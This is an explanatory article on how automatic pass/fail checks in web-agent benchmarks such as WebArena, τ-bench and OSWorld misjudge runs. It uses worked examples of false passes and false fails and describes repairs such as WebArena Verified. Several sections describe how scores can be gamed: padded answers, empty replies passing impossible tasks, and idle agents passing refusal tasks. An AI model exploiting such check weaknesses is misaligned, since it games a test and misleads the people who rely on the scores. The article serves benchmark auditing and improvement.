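# How Well Automatic Success Checks Track Whether a Web Agent Achieved Its Goal

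## Web agents, their goals and the checks that score them

A web agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by reading and operating web pages. The user describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent clicks, types and follows links until it decides it has finished. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks on test websites. The headline result is nearly always a success rate, the share of tasks the agent completed. Usually nobody watches the hundreds of attempts behind that number, and a short program instead inspects what each attempt left behind and returns pass or fail. The success rate is therefore reliable only to the extent that the program's results match the judgments of a careful person who reviews the same attempts.

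### One purchase, from request to verdict

*VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024) includes a task in which an agent must buy the least expensive red blanket from the "Blankets & Throws" category of a mock online shop. A sensible agent would open the category, sort it by price, look through the product photographs for something red, pick the colour on the product page if there is a choice, add the blanket to the cart and check out. At each step, the agent receives an observation, which consists of the page's address and its contents (as text, a screenshot or both), and replies with a single action, such as a click on a numbered element. It finishes with a stop action, which can include a message to the user. A *run*, which papers often call a trajectory, is the full record of what the agent saw, did and said during one attempt at one task.

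If all went well, the shop's database holds a new order when the agent stops, and the customer's account has a page that displays it. A check could examine either of these, the agent's closing message or the log of every step. The check for this task uses only the order page. It opens the page for the most recent order and looks for the product code B0983XCYK6 and the word "Red". The run scores 1 if both are there and 0 otherwise.

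For a purchase this is a fairly good test. It fails an agent that orders the wrong blanket, because the product code is different, and one that fills the cart but forgets to check out, because there is no new order. It also fails an agent that claims a purchase it never made. But an agent that ordered three blankets, or the blanket and a lamp, would pass, because both pieces of text would still be on the page. The user presumably wanted only the one blanket, though people seldom say so in a request. The check also cannot distinguish an agent that compared all the prices from one that took the first red blanket it saw and happened to be right.

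The product code came from a person, who had to find the right product first. Koh and colleagues had seven college students attempt 230 of the benchmark's tasks, and in many of the shopping tasks the students did not look through all the pages that might have held the cheapest product. If the person who wrote the check made the same mistake, an agent that finds a cheaper red blanket will fail. A product code also works only when a single product is right. Many products could satisfy a request like a green hoodie under $10, so for these Koh and colleagues instead had an image-reading model answer a question about the product's picture.

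### State, check and the two kinds of error

VisualWebArena takes its framework from an earlier benchmark, which Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, define in formal terms. At step t the websites are in some *environment state* s_t, which covers their databases as well as the page on display. The agent never sees the whole state. It receives an observation o_t, chooses an action a_t, and the websites' own code then determines the next state, s_(t+1). Success is the value of a reward function

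r(a_1, …, a_T; s_1, …, s_T)

whose inputs are every action and every state from the first step to the last, T. So on paper a verdict could depend on anything that happened during the run. In practice the author of each task picks out a small part of it, and for the blanket that part is one page of the final state.

A *check* is fixed code that inspects the observable results of a run and returns pass or fail. The checks in *WorkArena++* (2024), a benchmark of office tasks, are typical. Each is a function that may inspect the database and the current page and returns 0 or 1. A *false pass* is a pass for a run that did not achieve the goal, and a *false fail* is a fail for a run that did. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, call the absence of both "outcome validity", meaning that a run passes if and only if the task succeeded.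 They separate this from "task validity", which is whether success at the task requires the skill that the benchmark is supposed to measure. If an agent buys the right blanket by luck, the problem is one of task validity. The pass is still correct because the user has the right blanket.

Whether a check has scored a run wrongly depends on what the goal was, which is sometimes open to argument. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a run in which the company's model Opus 4.5 had to handle a flight booking under an airline's policy, and found and used a loophole in it. The run failed the evaluation as written, but in Anthropic's view the user got a better solution than the one the test expected. From the passenger's side, the verdict is a false fail, but an airline that had meant its policy to rule out that solution might well consider the verdict correct.

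### Why benchmarks score the outcome

A check can judge a run by its outcome (the state it left the environment in), its process (the steps the agent took) or the agent's own report of what it did. In an example from Anthropic, an agent may tell the user that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The report is the easiest of the three to collect but also the most likely to be wrong, since an agent that misread a page will repeat its mistake in the report.

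This division is less clear for tasks that ask a question. If the user wants to know when they last bought shampoo, the agent's answer is the outcome, so a check that compares it with a stored answer scores the outcome directly. If the task is to buy shampoo, the outcome is the order, and the agent's closing message is only a claim about it.

Several earlier benchmarks scored the process by measuring how closely the agent's actions matched a recorded reference sequence. Zhou and colleagues rejected this approach because they considered testing the result more reliable than comparing the text of two action sequences, and because they wanted to allow for the many valid ways to complete any reasonably complex task. If one agent reaches the blanket through the category menu and another through the search box, a reference sequence would penalise one of them even though both routes are valid.

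Human review is also expensive. The graduate students who tried a sample of WebArena's tasks took an average of 110 seconds per task. If reviewing a run took as long as doing the task, one pass through the benchmark's 812 tasks would take about 25 hours, and researchers would have to pay for those hours again for each new agent or new version of an existing one. Code does the same work almost for free and gives the same verdict each time on the same evidence. Anthropic lists speed, low cost, objectivity and reproducibility among the strengths of code-based grading. The main weakness on the same list is brittleness, because code fails valid results that do not match the expected pattern.

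*WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) still checks some of the agent's process. Each task has a short list of criteria, some about the outcome and some about required actions, such as viewing a certain chat history before writing a file about it. A run succeeds only if it meets all of them. Fixed code checks the criteria whose expected result is unambiguous, and a model judge, a language model that reads the run, makes the final decision on the rest.

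### The benchmarks

Most evidence about checks comes from a handful of benchmarks. WebArena has 812 tasks on working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a store-management system, and its checks compare answers, inspect URLs and pages, or query a site's data. VisualWebArena adds 910 tasks that require looking at images, on a shop, a forum and a classified-ads site. *WorkArena* (2024) covers routine office work on ServiceNow, a commercial workplace platform, and for forms and orders its checks query the platform's database for the entries the agent created. OSWorld extends the method from the browser to the desktop, with 369 tasks and scripts that inspect files, settings, databases and parts of the interface after the agent finishes. τ-bench has no graphical interface, and its agent serves a simulated customer of a shop or an airline by calling software tools.

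Agents' scores have risen considerably since 2023, when Zhou and colleagues' best agent, built on GPT-4, completed 14.41% of WebArena's tasks and students completed 78.24%. The best agents of November 2026 score 62.3% on WebArena-Pro, which has 300 new tasks on 20 sites. The two benchmarks use different tasks and checks, so the difference between the agents' scores doesn't measure progress, but it does mean there are far more successful runs for checks to identify than there were three years ago.

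Checks are repeatable only if the sites start each task in the same state. For example, a check that reads "the most recent order" would pass an agent that did nothing if an earlier attempt had bought the right blanket. Zhou and colleagues host their sites themselves and provide scripts that restore a fixed starting state. However, Kerboua and colleagues note that WebArena and VisualWebArena carry state over from one task to the next, so changes made during one task can contaminate the evaluation of a later one. WebArena-Pro restores every site before each task. Resetting is harder for WorkArena, which depends on remote copies of ServiceNow, and *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) faults it for having no deterministic reset.

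### From single verdicts to the success rate

Suppose that careful reviewers go through every run and that their judgement counts as the truth. Three ratios then describe the check:

- *Precision* is the share of passed runs that really succeeded.
- *Recall* is the share of really successful runs that the check passes.
- The *false-pass rate* is the share of really failed runs that the check passes.

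Precision and the false-pass rate are easy to confuse because both depend on the number of false passes. Precision is the share of passes that are correct, while the false-pass rate is the share of failed runs that the check passes. There are often many more failed runs than passes.

The reported success rate follows from the first two ratios. Take N runs, of which S really succeeded and P passed, and let B be the number that did both. By definition recall is B/S and precision is B/P. So B equals recall × S, and it also equals precision × P. Setting the two equal and dividing by N gives

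reported success rate = true success rate × recall / precision

since the reported rate is P/N and the true rate is S/N.

AgentRewardBench, which compared checks on web agents with expert reviewers, supplies a realistic pair of values: precision 0.838 and recall 0.559. Imagine an agent that truly succeeds in 30 runs out of 100. The check passes 30 × 0.559 = 16.8 of those. They make up 83.8% of all passes, so there are 16.8 / 0.838 = 20.0 passes in total, and the remaining 3.2 are false. (The fractions are averages over many sets of 100 runs.)

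| | Really succeeded | Really failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check passes | 16.8 | 3.2 | 20.0 |
| Check fails | 13.2 | 66.8 | 80.0 |
| Total | 30.0 | 70.0 | 100.0 |

The benchmark would report 20% for an agent whose true rate is 30%. The false-pass rate is 3.2 / 70, or a little under 5%. Anyone who audited this check by rereading the passed runs would be fairly satisfied, because five out of six of them are correct. But 13 of the 80 runs marked as failures actually achieved the goal, and a reader looking for inflated scores has little reason to check those.

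According to the formula, the reported rate is exactly right when precision equals recall, which happens when there are as many false passes as false fails. A check could therefore get a third of its verdicts wrong and still report the correct success rate, as long as those errors were split equally between the two types. A correct overall rate is thus weak evidence that the individual verdicts are correct.

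There is a further catch, which is that precision depends on the agent as well as on the check. A weak agent produces many failed runs, each of them a chance for a false pass, and few successes to set against them. It is therefore more natural to hold recall and the false-pass rate fixed and let precision move. The same relation then takes the form

reported rate = recall × true rate + false-pass rate × (1 − true rate)

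With recall at 0.559 and the false-pass rate at 4.6%, four agents of different strength would come out as follows.

| True success rate | Reported success rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.8% | 57% |
| 30% | 20.0% | 84% |
| 60% | 35.4% | 95% |
| 100% | 55.9% | 100% |

The weakest agent's reported success rate is almost exactly right, although more than two in five of its passes are false. The flawless agent's passes are all correct, but the benchmark misses nearly half of its successes. With real checks, recall and the false-pass rate will vary more from one agent to another, so the table shows a tendency and should not be used to correct published scores. The tendency matters now that agents are strong, because there are fewer failed runs for a check to pass wrongly than there used to be, and more successful runs for it to fail wrongly.

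Errors in the check also distort comparisons between agents. At these settings, a true improvement of ten points shows up as about five. If recall differs between two agents, say because one happens to phrase its answers in a form the check accepts, the benchmark can show a gap where there is none. For example, a second agent with the same true success rate of 30% and the same false-pass rate, but a recall of 0.75, would have a reported rate of 26%, compared with 20% for the first.

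## Checks on answers, web addresses and page content

Zhou and colleagues score WebArena's tasks by five methods, three for written answers and two for tasks that involve reaching a page or changing something on a site:

| Method | What it reads | Example task | Condition for a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The agent's answer | Name the customer with the most cancellations | Identical to "Samantha Jones" |
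| Partial match | The agent's answer | Find the name and email of the customer with a given phone number | Contains "Sean Miller" and "sean@gmail.com" |
| Model comparison | The agent's answer | Compare walking and driving times between two places | Means the same as "walking: 2h58min" and "driving: 21min" |
| Address match | The address of the final page | Open the merge requests (proposed code changes) assigned to me | Identical to a stored address |
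| Page program | Text from a page | Post a question about needing a car in New York | Newest post is in the "nyc" forum and contains "a car in NYC" |

As a rule, the more freedom a method leaves the agent, the fewer correct runs it fails and the more wrong ones it passes.

### Written answers

Suppose a user asks which national park is closest to a town in Maine, and the stored answer is "Acadia National Park". Under exact match, an agent that replies "Acadia National Park" scores 1, but one that replies "The closest national park is Acadia National Park" scores 0 because its text is not identical to the stored answer. The second reply is also correct, so the 0 is a false fail unless the instructions asked for the name alone. Zhu and colleagues count a reply that ignores a stated format as a real failure, which seems fair. Without such an instruction, the check partly measures how briefly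 an agent writes.

A wrong answer can pass exact match only if the stored answer is wrong too. Zhou and colleagues had two people work out each answer and a third settle any disagreement. This catches a mistake made by one person, but not one made by both.

Partial match gives a score of 1 if the stored text appears anywhere in the reply, so the full sentence about Acadia passes. "Acadia National Park is not the closest" also passes, as does a list of every national park in the country, because the method ignores everything around the stored text. Zhu and colleagues point out that an agent could exploit this by copying out all the content it finds on a site. Partial match still fails some correct answers, such as "Acadia NP", because they don't contain the stored text.

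When a correct answer can take many forms, Zhou and colleagues use a language model, a 2023 version of GPT-4, to decide whether the reply means the same as the stored answer. The model can accept "2 hour 58 minutes" or "2:58" for "2h58min", and it was almost always right in their own test of the method. But Zhu and colleagues found a clear false pass on a task that asked how long it would take to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The stored answer was 63 minutes. The agent gave 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53, and the model accepted this. A partial match on "63" would have rejected the answer.

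### Addresses and page elements

The address match compares the address of the page open when the agent stops with a stored address. In the merge-request example, the stored address ends with a filter for the user's name. Many sites show the same list under several addresses, for instance with an extra parameter for the sort order. An agent that stops on one of these variants fails the check even though it has shown the user the right list. The check can also pass an agent that has done only part of the task. If the user wanted a figure from the page, an agent that opens the page but never reports the figure can pass on the address alone.

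A page program consists of a locator that retrieves content and a list of keywords that the content must contain. For the question about cars, the program takes the address of the newest post from the final state and opens the post. It then runs a line of JavaScript that extracts the text of one page element with the class name "submission__inner". The run passes if the address contains "/f/nyc" and the text contains "a car in NYC".

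Errors in both directions are easy to construct. The post "Is a car necessary in NYC?" would fail even though it does what the user wanted, while the irrelevant post "I sold a car in NYC last week" would pass. Longer keywords would reject more irrelevant posts but also more good ones, because people can phrase the same question in many ways.

The locator also depends on the element's class name. If the site's developers change that name, the locator returns nothing and every run fails, however good the post is. This is a risk for benchmarks that send agents to live sites, while WebArena is fairly safe because its sites are frozen copies.

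### Impossible tasks

Some of WebArena's tasks have no solution. In one, the user asks for the mock shop's contact number, which the shop doesn't list. The stored answer is "N/A", and the agent should reply with something equivalent. Zhou and colleagues included these tasks to test whether agents make things up.

Zhu and colleagues found that the language model that compares answers accepted an empty reply as equivalent to "N/A", so an agent that stops immediately and returns nothing passes when the expected answer is "N/A". The success rates that Zhou and colleagues report for impossible tasks are all multiples of 1/36, which implies that there are 36 such tasks, or 4.4% of the 812. Zhu and colleagues give the same percentage as the score of an agent that does nothing. One of the real agents in the original paper, built on Google's text-bison model, scored 5.05%.

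A properly worded refusal can also be weak evidence that the agent looked for the answer. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-4 to stop if it believed a task was impossible, it passed 28 of the 36 impossible tasks, but it also declared 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible. An agent that gave up at that rate regardless of the task would pass only about 20 of the 36, so GPT-4 had some ability to tell impossible tasks from feasible ones. Still, the 28 refusals made up almost 30% of its 95 passes on the whole benchmark. Without the instruction, it passed only 16 impossible tasks, but its overall score rose from 11.70% to 14.41%.

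### The checklist audit

The findings about padded answers and empty replies come from a wider audit. Zhu and colleagues collected 17 benchmarks, most of which leading AI companies used between January 2024 and March 2025. They wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist from these benchmarks, earlier reports of faults and their own experience. Its items for text answers cover equivalent wording, negation, replies that list every possible answer, and answers simple enough to guess. They then scored ten of the benchmarks, giving one point for each item satisfied, and ran experiments to measure the faults they found. Seven of the ten had faults in outcome validity, seven in task validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results.

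By the audit's estimate, these faults inflate agents' scores on WebArena by 1.4 to 5.2%. If these are percentage points, 5.2 points would be more than a third of the best agent's score in 2023, but less than a tenth of a score of 60%. The estimate covers only errors in the agent's favour, so it does not show whether the reported scores are too high overall.

The case against WebArena is weakest on the accuracy of its language model. The audit's main text criticises Zhou and colleagues for using the model without validating its accuracy, but the appendix gives them the point for that item because they did test it. The walking-and-driving example shows that the model can make mistakes, but one example is little evidence of how often it does.

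In OSWorld, the desktop benchmark, Zhu and colleagues found an error in the opposite direction. Many of its browser tasks use live websites, and their checks find page elements by class name or by position in the page. By the time of the audit, changes to the sites' layout, addresses and functions had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered the Chrome score of UI-TARS, then the leading open-source agent on OSWorld, by 28 percentage points.

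It may be better to read the 28-point loss as the most that any agent could have lost, because the 13 broken tasks are 28% of the section's 46. To lose that much, UI-TARS would have had to pass all 13 with working checks, which would be surprising for an agent that failed other tasks in the section. The 13 tasks are also only 3.5% of OSWorld's 369, so the effect on the overall score was much smaller.

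OSWorld's maintainers released a repaired version, OSWorld-Verified, in July 2025. But if a task depends on a live site, the site's next redesign can break the check again. This fault is easier to notice than a padded answer because a task that every agent suddenly fails stands out in the results.

### WebArena Verified

El Hattami, Thakkar and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough repair of WebArena's own checks, described in *WebArena Verified*. They audited all 812 tasks, corrected checks that did not fit their tasks and clarified ambiguous instructions. They also replaced both partial matching and the language model with fixed comparisons. ServiceNow, which makes the workplace platform used in WorkArena, publishes the code.

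Under the new scheme, the agent ends by filling in a short structured form instead of writing a free sentence. It reports what type of task it performed (retrieving data, navigating to a page or changing something), whether it succeeded, and what data it found. In a worked example from ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, the user wants the monthly count of successful orders from January to May 2023. The agent returns a list of months and counts, but writes the months inconsistently, as "Jan", "Feb", "March", "April" and "May". The code first converts each value to a standard format for its type, so that "Jan" becomes "january" and the count 12 becomes 12.0, and then checks that the result equals the stored list. Similar rules handle dates, currencies, web addresses and coordinates.

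This fixes both errors in the Acadia example. The name goes into its own field, so a correct answer no longer fails because of the words around it. A list of every national park fails because the check compares the whole field with the expected answer.

For impossible tasks, the agent has to return a specific error code instead of "N/A". The codes in ServiceNow's *Handling of Unachievable Tasks* include ones for something that does not exist, a lack of permission and an action the site does not allow. An empty reply no longer passes, but an agent that always returned the "not found" code would still pass every impossible task with that code. An agent that correctly recognised a task as impossible but chose a similar code would fail. For example, if a shop has no button for deleting an account, it is not obvious whether the deletion is "not found" or "not allowed".

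The declared task type catches some runs that the old checks passed. In ServiceNow's example, an agent has to retrieve data but misunderstands and only opens the page where the data is. The old check tested only whether the agent had reached the page, so the run passed. Under the new check, the run fails because the agent reports "navigate" where the task requires "retrieve". However, part of the verdict now depends on how the agent labels its own work. An agent that opens the right page for the user and calls this "retrieve" would fail only because of the label.

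#### Network traffic or stored state

For tasks that involve reaching a page or changing something, El Hattami and colleagues also moved away from reading page elements. In the released code, the check infers a change in stored state from the request that should have caused it. According to ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* (2026), the evaluation function takes the task's number, the agent's structured response and a recording of the traffic between browser and site. It can run with the websites switched off, so it cannot be querying their databases. ServiceNow's *Evaluation* likewise lists only two kinds of evaluator, one for the response and one for network events. This differs from El Hattami and colleagues' abstract, which says that the benchmark verifies "backend state" and so suggests that the check reads the site's database.

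The recording contains each request's address and method, any data the browser submitted, and the server's status code. To check that an agent has posted a comment, the code can look for a request to the right address with the right text and a status code that indicates success. A new page layout will not break the check, although a change to the site's addresses could. Researchers can also rescore old runs whenever they correct a check. To do this with WebArena's page programs, they would have to keep the site in the state the agent left it in, or run the agent again.

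A successful request is good evidence of a change, but it doesn't confirm what is in the stored record. Web servers sometimes return a success code with a page that contains an error message, and a later action by the agent can undo an earlier one. By default, ServiceNow's *NetworkEventEvaluator* checks only the most recent matching request. This helps when an agent corrects a mistake, but an agent that submits the same comment twice would probably pass too.

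Other settings let a task's author list parameters to ignore, so that equivalent addresses can match. The sample verdict in ServiceNow's *Evaluation Results* also includes an expected "referer", the header that records which page the browser came from. If a task's author required that header, an agent that typed the address directly would fail, even though it reached the same page. Zhou and colleagues rejected reference sequences of actions to avoid penalising agents for their route in this way.

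#### The 11% reduction in false fails

El Hattami and colleagues report that the new checks reduced false fails by about 11% for the one baseline agent they evaluated. The size of the gain depends on what the 11% is a percentage of. In the earlier example, an agent with 30 real successes in 100 runs had 13.2 false fails and a reported score of 20.0%. If the 11% is a percentage of the false fails, the new checks would remove about 1.5 of them and raise the score to 21.5%. If it is a percentage of all the runs that really succeeded, they would remove 3.3 and raise the score to 23.3%. Most of the false fails would remain in both cases.

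One agent's result is also weak evidence about other agents. An agent that already gave bare answers would gain less from the structured format than one that wrote full sentences, and an agent that often mislabelled its tasks could score lower with it. The figure does not separate the effect of clearer instructions from that of better comparisons. It also does not cover false passes, although the stricter matching should reduce those too. Settling these questions requires human review of many agents' runs. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) applies this kind of review to a selection of 165 tasks.

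Scores reported under the name "WebArena" can rest on quite different checks. *Surfer 2* (2025) combines address and page checks with a majority vote by five copies of GPT-4.1 on the agent's final output. *Web$hell* (2026) uses the WebArena Verified evaluator, but on only 789 of the 812 tasks, because the Wikipedia data for the other 23 was not available for download. The hard subset of WebArena Verified also grew from 137 tasks in the paper's abstract to 258 in the released package. Such differences could easily account for a gap of a few points between two published scores.

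### Right answers without the intended work

Even a perfect comparison can only establish that an answer is right, not how the agent got it. An agent might find the benchmark's answer posted online and copy it. Like the lucky blanket purchase, this would be a failure of task validity, not a false pass.

Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, call the question of where a success came from "success provenance", and they ran an experiment to measure how much it can matter. They used questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. The agents could search a fixed store of documents for up to eight steps before answering. Each agent faced the same 135 questions under three conditions:

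- The store held only the documents that the benchmark provides.
- One document had an extra sentence that stated the correct answer.
- The same document had the same extra sentence, but with a wrong answer of the same type and similar length.

In one question, for example, the agent had to name the screenwriter of Alain Resnais's second film. With the original documents, it wrongly answered with Resnais and two other names. When the extra sentence named Alain Robbe-Grillet, the agent answered correctly, and when the sentence contained a wrong name, the agent gave that name.

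Luo and Peng ran every question through four interfaces to the same document store, which gave 540 runs per model and condition. An answer passed if it was identical to the stored one or had a token F1 score, which measures word overlap, of at least 0.80.

| Model | Original documents | Correct answer added | Wrong answer added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% |
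| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% |

Adding the correct answer raised success by 11 to 18 points. The agents might have used the answer, but any extra sentence might also have raised success by drawing their attention to a useful document. To rule this out, the wrong-answer condition changed only the answer itself. Success was 19.1 to 25.9 points higher with the correct answer than with the wrong one. Part of that gap arose because the wrong answer lowered success, which accounts for about 8 of the 25.9 points for Llama.

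An exposed answer can also hide differences between models. With the original documents, the larger Qwen model scored 5.0 points higher than the smaller one (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 10.2). When the correct answer was in the store, the larger model scored 0.6 points lower, well within the margin of error. The smaller model had got more questions wrong with the original documents, so the exposed answer could raise its score more.

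These small models answered questions from a document store and did not operate websites. Luo and Peng also planted the answers themselves. The experiment therefore shows how much an exposed answer can affect a score, but not how often web agents come across one.

In a variation on the experiment, Luo and Peng supplied the correct answer to 38 of the questions under a different name or in a different form, yet the larger Qwen model's success rate fell 10.5 points below its level with the original documents. They do not conclude that the help was harmful, because the form of the answer and the scorer's sensitivity to it had changed together. A likely explanation is that the model copied a valid alternative name and the comparison marked it wrong, much as exact match rejects the full sentence about Acadia.

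Whether reading the log of a run helps depends on what the reader looks for. Luo and Peng tested a simple detector that gives a run a high score if any single document the agent saw covers the words of both the question and its answer. When one added sentence gave the answer away, the detector ranked a run that had relied on it above a genuine success about 93 to 97% of the time, where chance would be 50%. They then split the answer across two documents, so that neither was enough on its own. The two models they tested still did 11.8 and 14.6 points better with the correct answer than with the wrong one, but the detector now ranked the run that relied on the added text higher only 38% of the time for Llama and 14% for Qwen2.5-32B.

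## Checks on stored application state

Many tasks end in a change to something an application stores, such as an order, a calendar entry or a spreadsheet. WebArena's page programs read the change from a page that displays it. A *state-based check* can also read the database or file directly, so a new page layout doesn't break it and the verdict doesn't depend on the agent's own account of its work. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AndroidWorld, a benchmark for agents that operate phones. AndroidWorld counts a text message as sent only when the phone's SMS database contains it.

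Reading the stored state also distinguishes an agent that did a task from one that only described it. In one run from *STAGE-Claw* (2026), an agent had to write a briefing on competitors and create events in Apple Calendar and an entry in Apple Notes. The briefing was good, but the agent put the events in a calendar file and the notes in a text file, and created nothing in either application. The run did not pass, though a reviewer who saw only the files might have accepted them.

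### Three ways to compare states

Every run of a task starts from the same prepared database or virtual machine snapshot. When the agent stops, the check queries the database, opens files or requests records from the application. Benchmarks differ mainly in how much of this data they compare and what they compare it with.

Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent to cancel order 1042 and refund the $40 to their card. The same customer has another open order, 1043. To cancel an order, the agent must enter a reason, and since the customer hasn't given one, either "no longer needed" or "ordered by mistake" would do. The author of this task could choose between three designs:

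- *Named fields.* The check tests whether order 1042 has the status "cancelled" and whether a $40 refund for it exists. It reads nothing else.
- *Whole final state.* The author prepares one reference copy of the database as it should look afterwards, and the check compares the agent's entire database with it.
- *Before and after.* The check compares snapshots from before and after the run and lists every row that the agent added, deleted or changed. The run passes if all the expected changes are there and no others.

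| What the agent did | Named fields | Whole final state | Before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled and refunded 1042, with the reference's reason | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The same, with the other acceptable reason | Pass | False fail | Pass |
| Cancelled 1043 instead | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Cancelled 1042 correctly, and 1043 as well | False pass | Fail | Fail |
| Cancelled 1042 but issued the refund twice | False pass | Fail | Fail |
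| Cancelled 1042 correctly but told the customer the refund was $60 | False pass | False pass | False pass |

Every run starts from the same state, so a list of changes contains no more information than the final state. The advantage of the before-and-after design is that the author can list the expected changes without specifying the reason, whereas a single reference copy has to contain one reason or the other.

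An advantage of the reference copy is that the author can produce it by carrying out the correct actions on a fresh database. If the shop automatically returns a cancelled item to stock, the copy will include the new stock count. An author who instead lists the expected changes has to remember to include the stock count, or the check will fail every correct run.

*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) formally defines the before-and-after design and applies it to 224 tasks on replicas of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. Its code sorts changed rows into added, deleted and updated rows, where an updated row has the same identifier but different contents. Each task has a list of assertions, which language models drafted and people reviewed. An assertion gives the type of change, the table, conditions on the fields and the number of rows that should match. For the cancellation,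 one assertion would require exactly one updated row in the orders table, with number 1042 and status "cancelled". Another would require exactly one added row in the refunds table, for order 1042 and $40.

The author also lists fields to ignore, such as the time of the last update. A run is "clean" if an assertion explains every change or the change affects only ignored fields. The verdict is then

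pass = clean × (all assertions hold)

where both factors are 0 or 1. Pysklo and colleagues multiply their partial-credit score by the same "clean" factor, so an agent that satisfies nine of ten assertions but alters an unrelated record gets nothing for the task. Every ignored field is also a place where the check cannot see an error. If the author ignores the cancellation reason, an agent that enters "customer deceased" will pass.

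τ-bench uses the whole-final-state design. Zhu and colleagues found that its check covers both the relevant and the irrelevant parts of the database. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) similarly reports that τ-bench's successor, τ²-bench, requires the final database to equal the one that the reference actions produce. Pysklo and colleagues appear to be mistaken in describing τ-bench as checking only the target state and not whether the agent changed anything else.

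### The checklist's requirements

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist has three requirements for checks that compare states:

- The reference must include every state that a successful run could end in.
- The check must inspect irrelevant state as well as relevant state, so that it can detect changes outside the task.
- The required state must be complex enough that random or trivial changes are unlikely to produce it.

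In the cancellation task, the requirement on end states covers the other acceptable reason, and the requirement on irrelevant state covers order 1043. A check on named fields easily accepts many end states but ignores everything else in the database. A comparison with one reference copy covers the whole database but does not easily accept more than one end state. None of the designs guarantees that the required state is hard to reach, because that depends on the task.

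Zhu and colleagues scored three benchmarks of interest here as follows:

| | Includes all acceptable end states | Inspects irrelevant state | Hard to reach trivially |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | Yes | Yes | No |
| WebArena | Yes | No | Yes |
| OSWorld | Yes | No | Yes |

The scores for acceptable end states look generous. Zhu and colleagues justify those for WebArena and OSWorld by citing the benchmarks' own papers, which describe how the checks should work. But WebArena's check for the question about cars would reject an acceptable post that used different words, and later evidence shows a similar problem in OSWorld.

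### An agent that does nothing

τ-bench fails the requirement on trivial states because some of its customers ask for things that the company's policy forbids. In one task, a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the booking, find that the ticket is non-refundable and decline. The correct final database is therefore identical to the starting one, and this task doesn't require any particular text in the reply. An agent that stops immediately passes.

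Zhu and colleagues tested an idle agent on τ-bench, and it passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o had scored 35% on the airline tasks. τ-bench also reports how often an agent passes the same task in every one of several attempts. The idle agent's airline score stays at 38% however many attempts there are, because it passes the same tasks every time. A second agent, which replied with all the data in the database, did slightly better, at 40% and 9.6%. It also passed a few tasks that require a short text such as "4", because the text appeared somewhere in its reply.

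A careful reviewer would fail these passing runs because the customer asked for something and received no answer, even though the database is correct and the airline has lost nothing. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) says τ-bench's comparison captures both whether the agent understood the task and whether it took the right actions. That is reasonable when the right outcome involves a change, but an unchanged database is weak evidence that the agent did either.

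Zhu and colleagues describe the result as an overestimate of 38%, but not every airline score is 38 points too high. An agent that looks up the ticket and correctly declines the request deserves its pass. A real agent's score is inflated only by the refusal tasks where it left the database unchanged for a bad reason, such as crashing, running out of steps or misunderstanding the request. Weak agents' scores are probably inflated the most, since these agents fail in such ways more often.

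#### Later versions

The later releases have changed the retail tasks more than the airline tasks. According to *When Should an Agent Refresh?*, the October 2025 release of τ²-bench still scores both sets of tasks by the database comparison and a check for required text. τ²-bench also has telecom tasks, and its simulated customers can use tools and change the shared state themselves, as *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) explains. The check for all 114 telecom tasks tests conditions on the final state, and for 20 of them it also tests for certain actions.

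The March 2026 release adds a model judge to 112 of the 114 retail tasks. The judge can check written statements about the run in addition to the database comparison, but only 40 of these tasks have any statements to check. The other 74 retail tasks depend on the database comparison alone. The airline tasks, where the idle agent did best, still use the database comparison and the required text. The developers also edited some tasks without changing their identifiers, so the 38% may no longer be exact, but an agent that does nothing should still pass any refusal task that has no required text.

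Requiring specific text in the agent's reply, as well as a matching database, adds another possible source of error. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a τ²-bench task in which a customer cancels two flight reservations and asks for the total cost of their other upcoming flights. The agent carried out all five expected actions correctly, and the database matched the reference. The agent then reported that the remaining flights cost $402 and $306, or $708 in total. The run failed because the check required "1628", a total that wrongly includes the reservations the customer had asked to cancel.

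### Office records and desktop files

WorkArena and OSWorld both check particular pieces of state, but very different ones. In WorkArena, the agent works in ServiceNow, and the check looks up certain records and fields (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*). If the task is to report a broken laptop, for example, the check can find the new incident record and compare its category, urgency and description with the expected values.

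*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) lists the parts of an OSWorld task as an instruction, a snapshot of a virtual machine with its open applications and files, and a script that inspects the machine at the end. Dong and colleagues divide the script's work between "getters", which fetch some part of the final state, such as a file or a setting, and "metrics", which compare it with what the task's author expected. Because the tasks cover many applications, authors have to choose a suitable getter and metric for each task.

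Alternative valid solutions cause more trouble in OSWorld than in WorkArena because desktop files can be correct in many different ways. A field in an office form usually accepts one value from a short list or a value given in the instruction, so correct records look much alike. But if a user wants the total of a spreadsheet column, one agent may enter a formula below the last number, another may type in the result, and another may leave a blank row and add a label. The user would probably accept all of these, but a script that checks for the formula in one cell would accept only one. Dong and colleagues found OSWorld scripts that rejected valid alternatives, while none of the 24 failed WorkArena runs in their sample was actually a success.

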